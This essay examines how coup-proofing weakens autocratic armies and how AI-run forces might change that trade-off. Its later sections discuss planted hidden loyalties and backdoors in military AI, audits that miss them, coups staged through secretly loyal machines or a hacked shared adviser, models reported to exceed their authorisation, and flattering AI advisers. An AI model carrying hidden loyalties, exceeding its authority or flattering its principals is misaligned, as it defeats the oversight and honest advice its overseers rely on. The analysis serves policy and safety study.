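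The reason for Saddam's decision is less clear. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the improvement to a change in how he saw the threats he faced. But Iran had been trying to overthrow him since 1982, and he made only small changes for four years. In her earlier account, she also reports that angry generals demanded more independence after Faw and Mehran. Saddam may have granted it partly because refusing had become dangerous. That would fit Sudduth's argument that rulers avoid provoking an army strong enough to resist, and would mean that a high coup risk can sometimes lead rulers to loosen control.

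Talmadge says that Saddam removed much of the Guard's top leadership after the war, as her theory predicts. But McMahon and Slantchev find that most of his senior commanders kept their posts or gained better ones. The two findings may cover different groups of officers, so it is unclear how far he returned to his old habits.

A more general weakness is that Talmadge knew how every battle had ended when she judged how well each army fought, although her three questions make those judgements easier to check. The ratings of initiative and leadership in Reiter and Stam's battle data had the same weakness. Her strongest evidence comes from changes within one country, because a different culture or form of government cannot explain why the 1st Division and the late-war Republican Guard improved.

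The comparisons support the limited conclusion that autocracies can fight well when their rulers have little fear of coups or come to fear a foreign enemy more.

### Russia's first month in Ukraine

Russia attacked Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with fewer than 200,000 troops, and many outside observers expected it to win quickly. By early April it had given up its attempt to take Kyiv and withdrawn from the north.

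Four days into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, *Authoritarian Military Power*, a commentary from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, suggested that coup-proofing and corruption partly explained Russia's poor performance. Small Russian units were operating alone and driving into ambushes, and columns without air defences were losing vehicles to Ukrainian drones. One would expect these failures if officers had rarely trained together and could not easily share information. The commentary links poor supplies and low morale to corruption, which dictators often tolerate to reward supporters. It also credits the Ukrainians for their success.

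This was a reasonable hypothesis at the time, but the same failures have other explanations.

| Early failure | Link to coup-proofing or personal rule | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many units learned of the invasion too late to prepare | A small, trusted circle made the plan | A surprise attack needs secrecy |
| Forces advanced on several fronts with poor coordination | A ruler may not want one general to control everything | Planners expected little resistance |
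| Tanks lacked infantry support | Weak, since no coup fear is needed to explain it | Units went to war at peacetime strength |
| Shortages of fuel, food and working vehicles | Corruption can be the price of loyalty | Ordinary theft, and supplies for only a short war |

Russia's shortage of soldiers is probably the hardest of its failures to blame on coup-proofing. Ukraine mobilised at once, while Russia waited until September 2022 to call up 300,000 reservists. President Putin's reluctance was political, but fear of public opinion explains it better than fear of his generals.

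Russia's practices before the war were also mixed. Putin had created a National Guard under a former bodyguard in 2016, and the security service monitored officers, both common forms of coup-proofing. But the army also held very large exercises every year, which a ruler who feared his officers would normally avoid. Putin had also kept Valery Gerasimov as chief of the general staff since 2012, which a ruler who relied on rotating his commanders would not have done.

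Talmadge's indicators conflict on Russia's coup risk. Putin's personal power suggests a high risk, but the military leadership last took part in a coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, which suggests a lower one. Personal rule could also have harmed the invasion without any coup-proofing, because Putin's advisers had little reason to challenge his belief that Ukraine would collapse.

The later fighting is a better test of whether fear of coups had crippled Russia's army, because a crippled army should have remained bad at most things. In 2023 Russian troops held deep, well-prepared defences in southern Ukraine and stopped a major Ukrainian offensive. Ukraine's army also struggled to combine tanks, infantry and engineers there, although its government had no comparable reason to hold its officers back. Mines, drones and artillery made combined attacks difficult for both sides, so Russia's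 failure to carry them out is weaker evidence of coup-proofing than it first appeared.

### Wagner and the generals who lost their posts

Wagner was a private military company under Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to Putin. It grew into a large force in 2022, partly by recruiting prisoners, and captured the city of Bakhmut in May 2023 after months of attacks with heavy casualties. Prigozhin publicly accused Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and Gerasimov of incompetence. In June, the ministry ordered volunteer fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Wagner's independence.

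On 23 and 24 June, Wagner's men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft. Prigozhin stopped the march within a day, after Belarus's president brokered a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later.

Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leaders, not Putin, so the mutiny was not clearly a coup attempt. It still shows the danger of a second army. Wagner had given the Kremlin a force outside the ministry's control, and that force became the most serious armed challenge to Putin in more than two decades. Few regular army units joined Wagner, but few on the ground tried to stop it either, much like the general in Paine's theory who stays in barracks and waits.

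The mutiny also took place in the second year of a large war. Talmadge and Piplani found that the risk of a coup falls in long wars because officers at the front have fewer chances to plot. Wagner's fighters had just left the front and were armed and near a lightly defended border, so they did not face this obstacle.

Several generals lost their posts afterwards. General Ivan Popov, who commanded an army on the southern front, was dismissed in July after complaining about casualties and poor support against Ukrainian artillery. General Sergei Surovikin, who had overseen construction of the southern defences and was thought to be close to Wagner, lost his command of the aerospace forces in August, while those defences were still holding back the Ukrainian offensive.

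These two dismissals look like the coup-preventing practices that Talmadge describes. The changes of 2024 are more ambiguous. In April the authorities arrested a deputy defence minister, Timur Ivanov, for corruption, and in May Putin replaced Shoigu with Andrei Belousov, an economist. Removing corrupt officials and putting an economist in charge of the military budget could help an army in a long war. But Shoigu moved to another senior post and Gerasimov kept his, so the men most responsible for the failures of 2022 suffered little for them.

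Meanwhile, the Russian army adapted. It fitted old bombs with wings and guidance so aircraft could release them from a safer distance, improved its jamming, and built up specialised drone units. It attracted recruits with high pay and increasingly attacked in very small groups of infantry. It gained ground with these methods in 2024 and 2025, but slowly and with heavy losses, and at the start of 2026 Russia still did not control all of the Donetsk region.

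This adaptation partly supports Talmadge's argument that war can push a ruler towards better practices, but it differs from what Saddam achieved in 1988. Small assault groups and drones need less coordination between large units than the recapture of Faw did, so Russia may have adopted tactics that avoid its weaknesses without correcting them. Russia also has far more people and weapons than Ukraine, so its gains alone are weak evidence that it now uses those resources well.

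### The dismissals in China

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed an unusual number of senior officers since 2023. The leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, lost their posts that summer, and Defence Minister Li Shangfu lost his in October. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

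Some analysts think the dismissals weaken the force by removing experienced commanders, disrupting planning and teaching the remaining officers to avoid attention. Zhang was one of the few senior officers who had seen combat, in the border fighting with Vietnam. Other analysts think Xi is preparing the army for war by removing people who bought promotions or stole money meant for weapons. In 2022, the Dickey Center had already asked whether his 2015 reforms had fixed the army's long-standing problems with corruption and coup-proofing.

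Talmadge's theory gives no clear prediction for China. A strong ruling party should make coups unlikely, but Xi has concentrated so much power in himself that the party may protect him less than it protected Hanoi's leaders. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so neither view has been tested in battle.

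## Which costs of coup-proofing disappear if the machines obey one ruler

A ruler whose machines could not turn on him would have little reason to coup-proof them. The finding that coup-proofed armies do worse may therefore not apply to a dictator with AI that obeys him. He might be as free to organise his forces for war as North Vietnam's leaders were.

No ruler yet has a force in which machines do most of the fighting and planning, so the argument concerns a future force. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the United States, AI has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, but wider use still faces political, testing and oversight obstacles.

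### Why a fearful ruler would want machines

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), published by the American think tank CNAS, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that people who discuss only the military robots of wealthy democracies may miss important trends. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argues that both democracies and autocracies have a motive to adopt military AI. Democracies can put fewer soldiers at risk, while autocracies, which do not trust their people, gain from relying less on humans to fight and from leaving some military decisions to algorithms. He was writing about narrow AI, which does deliberately limited tasks, so his argument does not require machines that can replace a general.

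Heather Roff made a related argument in a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva. She starts from the theory that a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters he cannot do without. A leader who relies on violence has to keep those who carry it out satisfied. Autonomous weapons need no pay or status, so a ruler who had them would not have to worry about keeping them satisfied, and he could use them to frighten the rest of his coalition into supporting him.

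Roff accepts that a ruler still needs a bureaucracy, whose members want something in return for their support. But she points out that every past system of oppression relied on people to terrorise the population, so history may be a poor guide to a system that does not. She also accepts that people might eventually rise up against automated repression. Whether the ruler survived would depend on his regime, money and technology.

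Her essay is about repression, and she expects autocrats to want these weapons mainly for use at home. Machines that track protesters do not stop an armoured division, so a ruler who bought them for that would be safer but no better armed for war. His army could benefit indirectly, because with a reliable guard in the capital he might dare to let his human soldiers train properly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to whole armies and governments. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because developers could make it loyal to one person. This argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts and robots that fully replace soldiers, both far beyond what existed in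 2025.

They also describe how a democracy could end up with such machines. During a crisis, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president.

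*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways human security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it or let others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. The ruler would like to be rid of both restraints. The paper says that AI systems do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction "if successfully controlled". Most objections to the argument concern that condition.

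### The two generals and the machines

In the earlier example, the competent general had a 0.8 chance of winning a war and a 0.15 chance of seizing power, against 0.5 and 0.02 for the loyal one. Now add a machine force that fights as well as the competent general's army and carries only the loyal general's coup risk. If w is the chance of war, the ruler survives with probability

0.98 × (1 − 0.2w).

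| Chance of war | Ruler survives, loyal general | Ruler survives, competent general | Ruler survives, machine force | Country loses a war, loyal general | Country loses a war, machine force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 85% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 88% | 82% | 94% | 10% | 4% |
| 41% | 78% | 78% | 90% | 20% | 8% |
| 70% | 64% | 73% | 84% | 35% | 14% |
| 100% | 49% | 68% | 78% | 50% | 20% |

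The ruler does best with the machines if there is any chance of war, and equally well with the machines or the loyal general if there is none. He no longer has to choose between his own safety and his country's. A ruler who would have picked the loyal general now wins 80 percent of his wars instead of 50.

Obedient machines improve performance in battle only for rulers who fear their officers. A ruler who would have chosen a competent general anyway, because war was likely, would be safer with the machines but would not win more wars. In battle, North Vietnam's leaders would have gained little from them, while Saddam Hussein could have gained a great deal in 1980.

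The example also assumes that the machines fight well. They have to win more than half of their wars to be a better choice than the loyal general, and a government may not know beforehand whether they will. Machines remove the danger of building a good army, but a ruler who could survive any defeat would still have no personal reason to pay for one.

### Promotion and recruitment

Machines have no careers, so a ruler has no reason to hold back the best ones. If one version of a targeting program does better than the others, he can install it everywhere without creating a popular hero. He does not have to rotate it to stop it from gaining a following, and he can keep a copy if he removes it, so he does not lose decades of experience.

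Automation would also ease the shortage of trusted people that Quinlivan found in Iraq and Syria. Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, mentions a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that rate, 10,000 drones would need 50 operators at a time, or 150 working in three shifts. Quinlivan's figures imply that a community can supply about one soldier for every seven members, so a clan of just over 1,000 could provide all the operators, whereas one division of soldiers needs a community of 70,000. The real number would be higher, because a war is much harder than a demonstration and the drones also need people to repair, arm and transport them.

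The remaining jobs would require more skill, however. Horowitz expects that even semi-autonomous battle-management systems will require armies to recruit, train and promote people who understand both military operations and how the AI works. Suppose a country has 1,000 people who could adapt and test such systems well. If they are spread evenly through the population, a tribe with 0.1 percent of the people, like Saddam's, would contain about one of them. The ruler would then have to choose between loyal technicians and competent ones, as he once did with generals.

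Bad appointments could also do more harm, because an incompetent chief engineer could damage the software of the whole force, whereas an incompetent colonel harms only one regiment.

### Training and command

Exercises would worry a ruler much less if he alone could use the skills they taught. Much of the practice can also take place in simulation, which gives nobody cover for moving tanks towards the capital.

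A force that mixed people and machines would get only part of this benefit. In the earlier combined-arms example, an attack succeeded only if all five units did their part, and coup-proofing cut its chance of success from 59 to 17 percent. Suppose machines that do their part 90 percent of the time replace three of the units, while the two human units still do theirs 70 percent of the time. The attack then succeeds 36 percent of the time. Replacing a fourth unit raises this to 46 percent, still well below 59 percent because of the one remaining human unit. The ruler may also forbid that unit to train with the machines.

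A ruler could drop the separate chains of command that kept his forces from combining against him. A drone unit could then request fire directly from the nearest artillery instead of going through a common headquarters. The ruler could also send his best weapons to the front, since he would no longer need them near the palace to guard against his own army.

But one person cannot command a whole war. A ruler who works sixteen hours a day and spends five minutes on each important order can approve 192 a day. Horowitz notes that machines can greatly speed up operations even when humans still make the final decision to use lethal force, but much of that speed would be lost if every important order had to wait for the ruler. He therefore has to let other people give orders.

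The ruler can have the developers train the machines to reject any order directed against him. But plotters would disguise their orders. They might ask for air-defence units and drones to move closer to the capital before an expected raid, a normal request in wartime. Forethought sees a similar difficulty for AI companies that try to detect misuse, because some steps towards a coup look like legitimate work and the pattern may appear only over many sessions. Machines that refused every suspicious movement would also refuse some that the war required. Tight command would therefore still reduce military effectiveness, though less than it did in Saddam's army.

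### Information

Automated reports would be much less likely to understate losses as they moved up the chain of command. If sensors recorded the loss of 200 drones, the ruler would see that figure unless a frightened official changed it. He would also have no reason to forbid neighbouring units to share information, as Thieu did with his officers.

Honest reports from the front do not guarantee honest advice, because developers can train an AI system to please its user. A ruler who rewards developers for agreeable answers may get constant flattery. But if he wants a blunt assessment, he could get one more easily from AI than from human advisers, who might fear for their lives if they gave it.

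A single system that informs everybody is also a valuable target. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all those officers at once that the military supports the coup and the matter is settled. Iraqi officers hid bad news from each other out of fear, which slowed their army, but no plotter could have deceived them all with a single message.

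### The people behind the machines

The ruler still depends on the people who build and update the machines and hold their control codes, and these people become the new guardians. When machines replace some human work, the human work that complements them becomes more important, a principle Brookings (2020) takes from the economics of technology. An automated army would need fewer people, and each would have more power over it.

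Many of them would not work for the state. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), states remain legally accountable for military action but increasingly rely on companies for computing power, models, data infrastructure and interfaces. Klare reports in *AI Goes to War* (2026) that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A dictator without an AI industry would have to import his systems. Roff expects such states to buy them openly or on the black market, which would leave the buyer dependent on foreigners he cannot arrest.

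*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with an automated army of "total loyalty" and lists ways to take that army from him, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-attacks. The attackers could be a foreign enemy or people at the companies that built the force.

A ruler could not discover such a change by inspecting his weapons. Horowitz points out that a remotely piloted drone and one flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because the difference is in the software. The same is true of two drones that obey different people, and a single software update could change whom a drone obeys.

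How much this reduces the machines' appeal depends on how likely the new guardians are to seize power. If g is that probability, the ruler prefers the machines to the loyal general when the chance of war is above

(g − 0.02) / (0.29 + 0.2g).

| Chance that the new guardians seize power | Ruler prefers the machines when the chance of war is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 15% | 41% |
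| 30% | 80% |
| 40% | Never |

If the technicians are as dangerous as the competent general was, the old 41 percent threshold applies again. Below it, the ruler does better with a weaker army that he trusts.

The technicians may be less dangerous because they have no troops who would follow them out of admiration, and the ruler can watch 150 people much more closely than 100,000. A commenter on Roff's essay suggested that a few armed loyalists could guard many unarmed remote operators gathered in a small number of places, with digital records of everything the operators did.

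But they would also need fewer accomplices. If each plotter has a 5 percent chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, two technicians would keep a plot secret 90 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a group of twenty. A technician acting alone would have no accomplice who could betray him.

A technician might also not have to fight his way into the palace, because his codes could control the machines guarding it. In the earlier example from McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who had to fight his way in stayed loyal if the enemy was more than about 5.3 times as strong as the ruler's defences. A technician who was certain to win that fight would stay loyal only if the enemy was more than 12 times as strong. But an unknown technician might find it hard to rule, and if he expected to keep only half of the prize, an enemy more than twice as strong would be enough to keep him loyal.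 The new guardians could therefore be more or less dangerous than generals, depending largely on whether the country would accept them as its rulers.

### Two keys and several suppliers

One precaution is to require two officials to approve every major order. If each has an independent 15 percent chance of being disloyal, both are disloyal only about 2 percent of the time, which is as safe as the loyal general. But if each can be reached 95 percent of the time, the force cannot receive major orders about 10 percent of the time, which is dangerous during an attack. The ruler could keep an override for such moments, but anyone who stole it would control the whole force.

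The ruler could also buy from several companies and set their machines to watch each other, as rulers have long done with armies and presidential guards. Forethought recommends that democratic governments use several independent suppliers and let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Whether using several suppliers protects a ruler depends on what the loyal machines do during a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of having planted a hidden loyalty. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least one has done so is about 14 percent, and the chance that at least two have is below 1 percent. Three suppliers are therefore much safer than one if a coup needs most of the force, but almost three times as dangerous if a third of it is enough.

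A coup may well need only a small part of the machines. In his AXRP interview, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the military that they have already won. Davidson thinks a coup could work if a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. To prevent this, the ruler's other machines would have to resist without waiting for his orders. They would then have to judge for themselves who the rightful ruler is, and plotters could try to deceive them.

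Splitting the machines among suppliers would also bring back some of the old costs in battle. A connection that lets one company's drones pass targets to another company's guns could carry false orders or malicious code. A suspicious ruler might forbid such connections and lose the fast cooperation that made the machines attractive. This cost is probably the most likely to survive automation, because it comes from the ruler's distrust of the suppliers, even if they are all loyal.

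### Hidden loyalties and imperfect obedience

A supplier could also sell the ruler machines that seem to obey him but serve someone else. Forethought regards the leaders of AI companies as the most likely source of such secret loyalties. If a company uses its AI to build the next generation, a chief executive could have one compromised system pass its loyalty on to its successors. The original tampering might then have happened several generations before the system that the military tests.

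In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought that developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into existing AI systems, and that it would be hard to corrupt a prominent system unnoticed. They expected this to change. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside tests of language models missed a planted loyalty unless the testers knew whom it favoured, but checks of the training data caught it.

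A dictator would therefore want auditors who can access and understand the training data. But a skilled auditor could find a hidden loyalty in the machines and take a bribe to keep quiet about it, betraying the ruler as a competent adviser could in Egorov and Sonin's model. A less skilled auditor would be safer but might miss the hidden loyalty.

Hidden loyalties among the machines need not weaken an army until somebody uses them. A ruler who wrongly trusted his machines could fight a successful war with them and lose power afterwards. Coup-proofing depends on what the ruler fears, so he would still divide and restrict a loyal force if he distrusted it. His army would get the full benefit only if the machines were loyal and he believed they were.

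The machines' obedience is also unproven. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their advanced models had acted beyond what they were authorised to do. Even if such a model is not plotting against anyone, it could attack a target the ruler wanted to spare or widen a war he hoped to keep small. Soldiers usually exceed their orders a few at a time, but thousands of copies of the same model could make the same mistake on the same day. A ruler who worried about this would put human supervisors over the machines, and those supervisors could turn on him.

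### The years before the machines are ready

A ruler who decides to automate his army still has to survive until the machines can protect him. Officers who expect to lose their jobs and influence have a reason to attempt a coup while they still command troops, just as armies sometimes do when a ruler starts to build a rival guard. If the change takes five years and the risk of a coup stays at 2 percent a year, the ruler has about a 90 percent chance of surviving that long. If his plans raise the risk to 10 percent a year, his chance falls to 59 percent.

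A cautious ruler might first automate fixed air defences or supply, which cannot seize a palace, just as Saddam seems to have tolerated skilled bridge-builders. He would automate his tanks and infantry last, although coup-proofing damages them most. He might also wait until after a failed coup, when the army is least able to object.

Sudduth's argument that rulers avoid provoking an army strong enough to resist also applies to automation. Rulers with weak or loyal officers could automate most safely, but those with loyal officers have the least to gain on the battlefield. A ruler who fears a strong army would gain the most from obedient machines but would also run the greatest risk in ordering them.

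## What lawful institutions would still add in wartime

Machines that obeyed one ruler could let him avoid much of the military weakness that coup-proofing causes. They would not make him more careful about starting wars or more willing to hear that he is losing one. Accountable states may do better at both because other people can question, overrule and replace the leader, which has little to do with soldiers' loyalty. Those people may also help a state drop a failed plan and keep its allies' trust.

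### Choosing wars

The selection effect depends on how much a leader would suffer from a defeat, and obedient machines would shield a ruler from the consequences. The dictator in the earlier example faced a 10 percent chance of execution after a lost war, and he attacked only when his chance of victory was above 70 percent. If loyal machines cut his risk of execution to 2 percent, he would attack whenever his chance of victory was above 36 percent. Assuming, as before, that the available wars are spread evenly across all chances of victory, he would win 68 percent of the wars he starts instead of 85 percent.

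Automation would also make an elected leader less careful by reducing casualties, which are part of the reason voters turn against a war. If she lost office after 25 percent of defeats instead of 50 percent, the minimum chance of victory at which she would go to war would fall from 55 to 40 percent, and she would win 70 percent of her wars instead of 78 percent. In this example the two leaders end up almost equally careless.

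Ruler-obedient AI could still calculate the odds correctly, but the ruler would not need anyone else's consent to attack. Institution-deferring AI would not attack another country without legal authorisation, so a leader would first have to persuade a cabinet or a legislature. That requirement exposes the plan to questions, but it did not prevent the wars in Vietnam and Lebanon. Downes also found that democracies' advantage in choosing wars was small once he counted draws, so a ruler with obedient AI may not lose much by lacking it.

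### Candour or flattery

An AI adviser would lack the motives that make a dictator's generals hide bad news, but it might still flatter him. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering.

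*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three well-known models by asking them questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58 percent of cases, going from wrong to right in 44 percent of all cases and from right to wrong in 15 percent. A ruler who objects to a gloomy forecast is also disputing a model's answer, and he will often be wrong.

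*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 models and human respondents judged things people said they had done. The models endorsed the behaviour about 50 percent more often than the humans. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

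Neither experiment concerned military advice, and newer models may flatter less. The participants' preference for flattery is the more worrying result, because it suggests that a ruler comparing two advisers may keep the worse one. Consulting ten copies of that adviser would not help him, since they would share its tendency to flatter.

Elected leaders have the same weakness. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he worries less about rogue drone swarms than about senior officials who know little about AI and trust it too much. Soldiers in the field have procedures, training and incentives that reduce this danger, but their leaders may not.

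An accountable state's advantage therefore comes from outside checks rather than the leader's own adviser. A parliamentary committee, an auditor or a newspaper can put the same question to a different AI system and publish the answer. AI that obeys the ruler would not face that check unless the ruler allowed it, and a ruler in Egorov and Sonin's "informational bubble" has reasons not to.

### The data and judgment behind the machines

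In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that military AI depends on institutions more than its enthusiasts realise. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. For example, AI can forecast rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgment about how much someone minds getting wet.

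Businesses have used AI most successfully where they have plenty of data and agree on the goal. A ride-hailing company, for example, has records of millions of trips and wants the quickest route. Institutions make this possible by setting common standards, keeping records and settling disagreements. In war, data are scarce and the enemy tries to corrupt them, while politicians and generals disagree about what they want. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour automation, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds only one that war seems to meet more easily, a tolerance for error, though not in a hostage rescue.

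He therefore expects AI to be most useful in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, where military work resembles civilian work. He also expects enemies to poison the data and to fight in places and by methods that the systems were not trained for. An army that relies on AI would then need more skilled people to repair and redirect the systems.

Lindsay thinks that AI strengthens strong institutions of any kind, not only democratic ones. He calls this "great news for authoritarians", mainly because AI helps them with censorship and surveillance. A dictator also has an advantage in judgment, since he can settle an argument about goals by decree. His weakness is data, because an army whose officers have falsified reports for years has poor records for training AI. North Vietnam's army, whose units discussed their failures openly, might have had good ones.

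Lindsay's argument is partly out of date. He described AI as a tool for prediction, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that carry out software projects on their own. Yet the drones that work in Ukraine fit Lindsay's account. According to Horowitz, some can finish an attack after jamming cuts the operator's link, because developers have trained them to recognise a short list of targets. Recognising a Russian tank is a well-defined problem, unlike predicting an enemy's next strategy. Better models may narrow that difference, but the enemy can still look for whatever they handle badly.

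### Abandoning a failed plan

Obedient machines would make some corrections faster. If a targeting program fails against a new kind of decoy, engineers can fix it once and send the new version to every unit, whereas retraining a human army takes months.

But somebody has to notice the failure and be allowed to act on it. Lindsay recalls that David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the American missile defence programme, observed that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A ruler who is afraid of his technicians would not want them to change weapon software at the front, because a change could also alter whom the weapons obey.

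A harder case is a plan that fails because the leader will not give it up. In May 1940, after the campaign in Norway went wrong, the House of Commons debated the conduct of the war, and Neville Chamberlain resigned although he had won the vote. His successor, Winston Churchill, had run much of that campaign as head of the navy, so the change was not simply a punishment for failure. Even Fascist Italy had a way to remove its leader. In July 1943, two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily, the party's Grand Council voted against Mussolini, and the king had him arrested.

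Ruler-obedient AI would close this route. If obedient machines had guarded Mussolini, the Council's vote would have changed nothing. Leaving the war did not spare Italy, since German troops occupied much of the country, and elected governments can also persist with a bad war, as the United States did in Vietnam. A ruler can also correct his own mistakes, as Saddam Hussein did when he loosened his control over the Republican Guard after the defeats of 1986 and stayed in office. But with obedient machines, nobody else in the state could correct them.

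### Trust between allies

Democracies have fought in larger coalitions, at least since 1945, and Ajin Choi thought their veto players and open politics made them better partners. A ruler with obedient AI would offer his allies neither. He could withdraw his drones from an ally's front with a single order, and no general could delay it or warn the ally.

Institution-deferring AI might refuse such an order if a treaty had the force of domestic law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) suggests in passing that AI that follows the law could make treaties easier to enforce. But the ally would have to take this on trust, because it cannot see from outside whom a drone obeys. Treaties also usually allow a member to leave, so the refusal might last only until the notice period ends.

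Machines may weaken alliances for both kinds of state. Lindsay argues that a war tests how much each side is willing to suffer, and that fighting with robots shows little about this. The same should apply to promises to defend an ally. A government that stations 5,000 soldiers in an ally's border towns ties itself to the ally's defence, since an attack would kill its own citizens. If it stations 5,000 drones there instead, it can accept their loss and stay out of the war. The ally might then care more about whether the government's institutions bind its leader to the promise, which would favour the accountable state, but no historical case tests this.

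### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose one design for deference, a "law-following AI" that is loyal to the person or organisation it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their employer and is worth the risk. A henchman may obey traffic laws, but only to avoid attention, as a drug smuggler does.

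In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her campaign for re-election uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers would have reasons to refuse, including the threat of prison, which does not deter software. The agents will obey unless their developers have built them to refuse such orders. The order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution.

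*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) borrows the idea that an agent keeps its own duty to obey the law from the ordinary law on employees and other agents, who remain answerable for crimes they commit on a superior's instructions. Programmers have worked with the opposite model. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded such "unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does.

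O'Keefe and colleagues think it is no longer necessary to translate a few legal rules into code, the approach earlier writers imagined, because current models can read statutes and reason about them. They would have AI agents prioritize the core of constitutional and criminal law rather than obey every law, and would let them take some legal risks. They would also require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before the government used it in a sensitive role.

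Their design differs slightly from institution-deferring AI, which also checks whether the person giving an order is entitled to give it. In government the two designs are largely the same, because the constitution sets out who may command the army.

Developers do not yet know how to make AI reliably follow any set of rules, so an agent built to obey the law may break it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that existing laws may fit machines badly, because many depend on a person's intent and because some acts that are harmless when a human does them could do harm at the speed and scale of AI. The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the discussions of more than forty scholars and does not attempt to state a consensus.

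### What deference could cost in a war

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that from the employer's point of view every legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". In a war, these constraints could lead to delay, refused orders and disputes over who is in charge.

Delay is probably the smallest of these for ordinary fighting. Rules of engagement settle most legal questions before a battle, so a ship's automatic gun does not need a new ruling for each incoming missile. Jamming makes advance decisions necessary anyway, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive authorization. Delay matters more for unusual orders, such as a strike on a country that has not yet entered the war. Human lawyers already review many such orders.

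Wrongful refusals are a bigger danger. The combined-arms attack succeeds 59 percent of the time when each of five units does its part 90 percent of the time. If each unit also wrongly refuses 2 percent of its orders, independently of the others, the attack succeeds 53 percent of the time. Coup-proofing cut the success rate to 17 percent, and units would have to wrongly refuse about 22 percent of their orders to do as much damage.

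If all five units run the same model, their refusals may coincide. The attack then succeeds 58 percent of the time, which is better on average, but one disputed order could stop a whole offensive. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal would try to cause one, for example by placing guns beside a hospital.

Commanders would soon lose patience with even a low error rate and look for a way around the check. If one order in 10,000 is unlawful and the machines wrongly refuse 2 percent of lawful orders, they refuse about 200 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Jordan Schneider describes a similar reaction in his interview with Horowitz. He got tired of approving a coding agent's requests and found a setting that turned them off.

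Disputes over authority are rarer and potentially much worse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so machines that did not follow his interpretation might intrude on his powers, while machines that always followed it would restrain him very little. If courts decided instead, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government machine at once, so they suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such cases. Many questions about war, however, never reach a court.

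Lawful authority can be a poor guide, as it was in France in 1940. Marshal Pétain became prime minister legally and signed an armistice with Germany. General de Gaulle, a junior minister in the previous government, called on the French to keep fighting. Most of the armed forces obeyed Pétain, and in September his troops at Dakar fought off a British and Free French expedition. Institution-deferring AI would probably have sided with Pétain too. Ruler-obedient AI would have obeyed whoever held the codes, which would not necessarily have been better.

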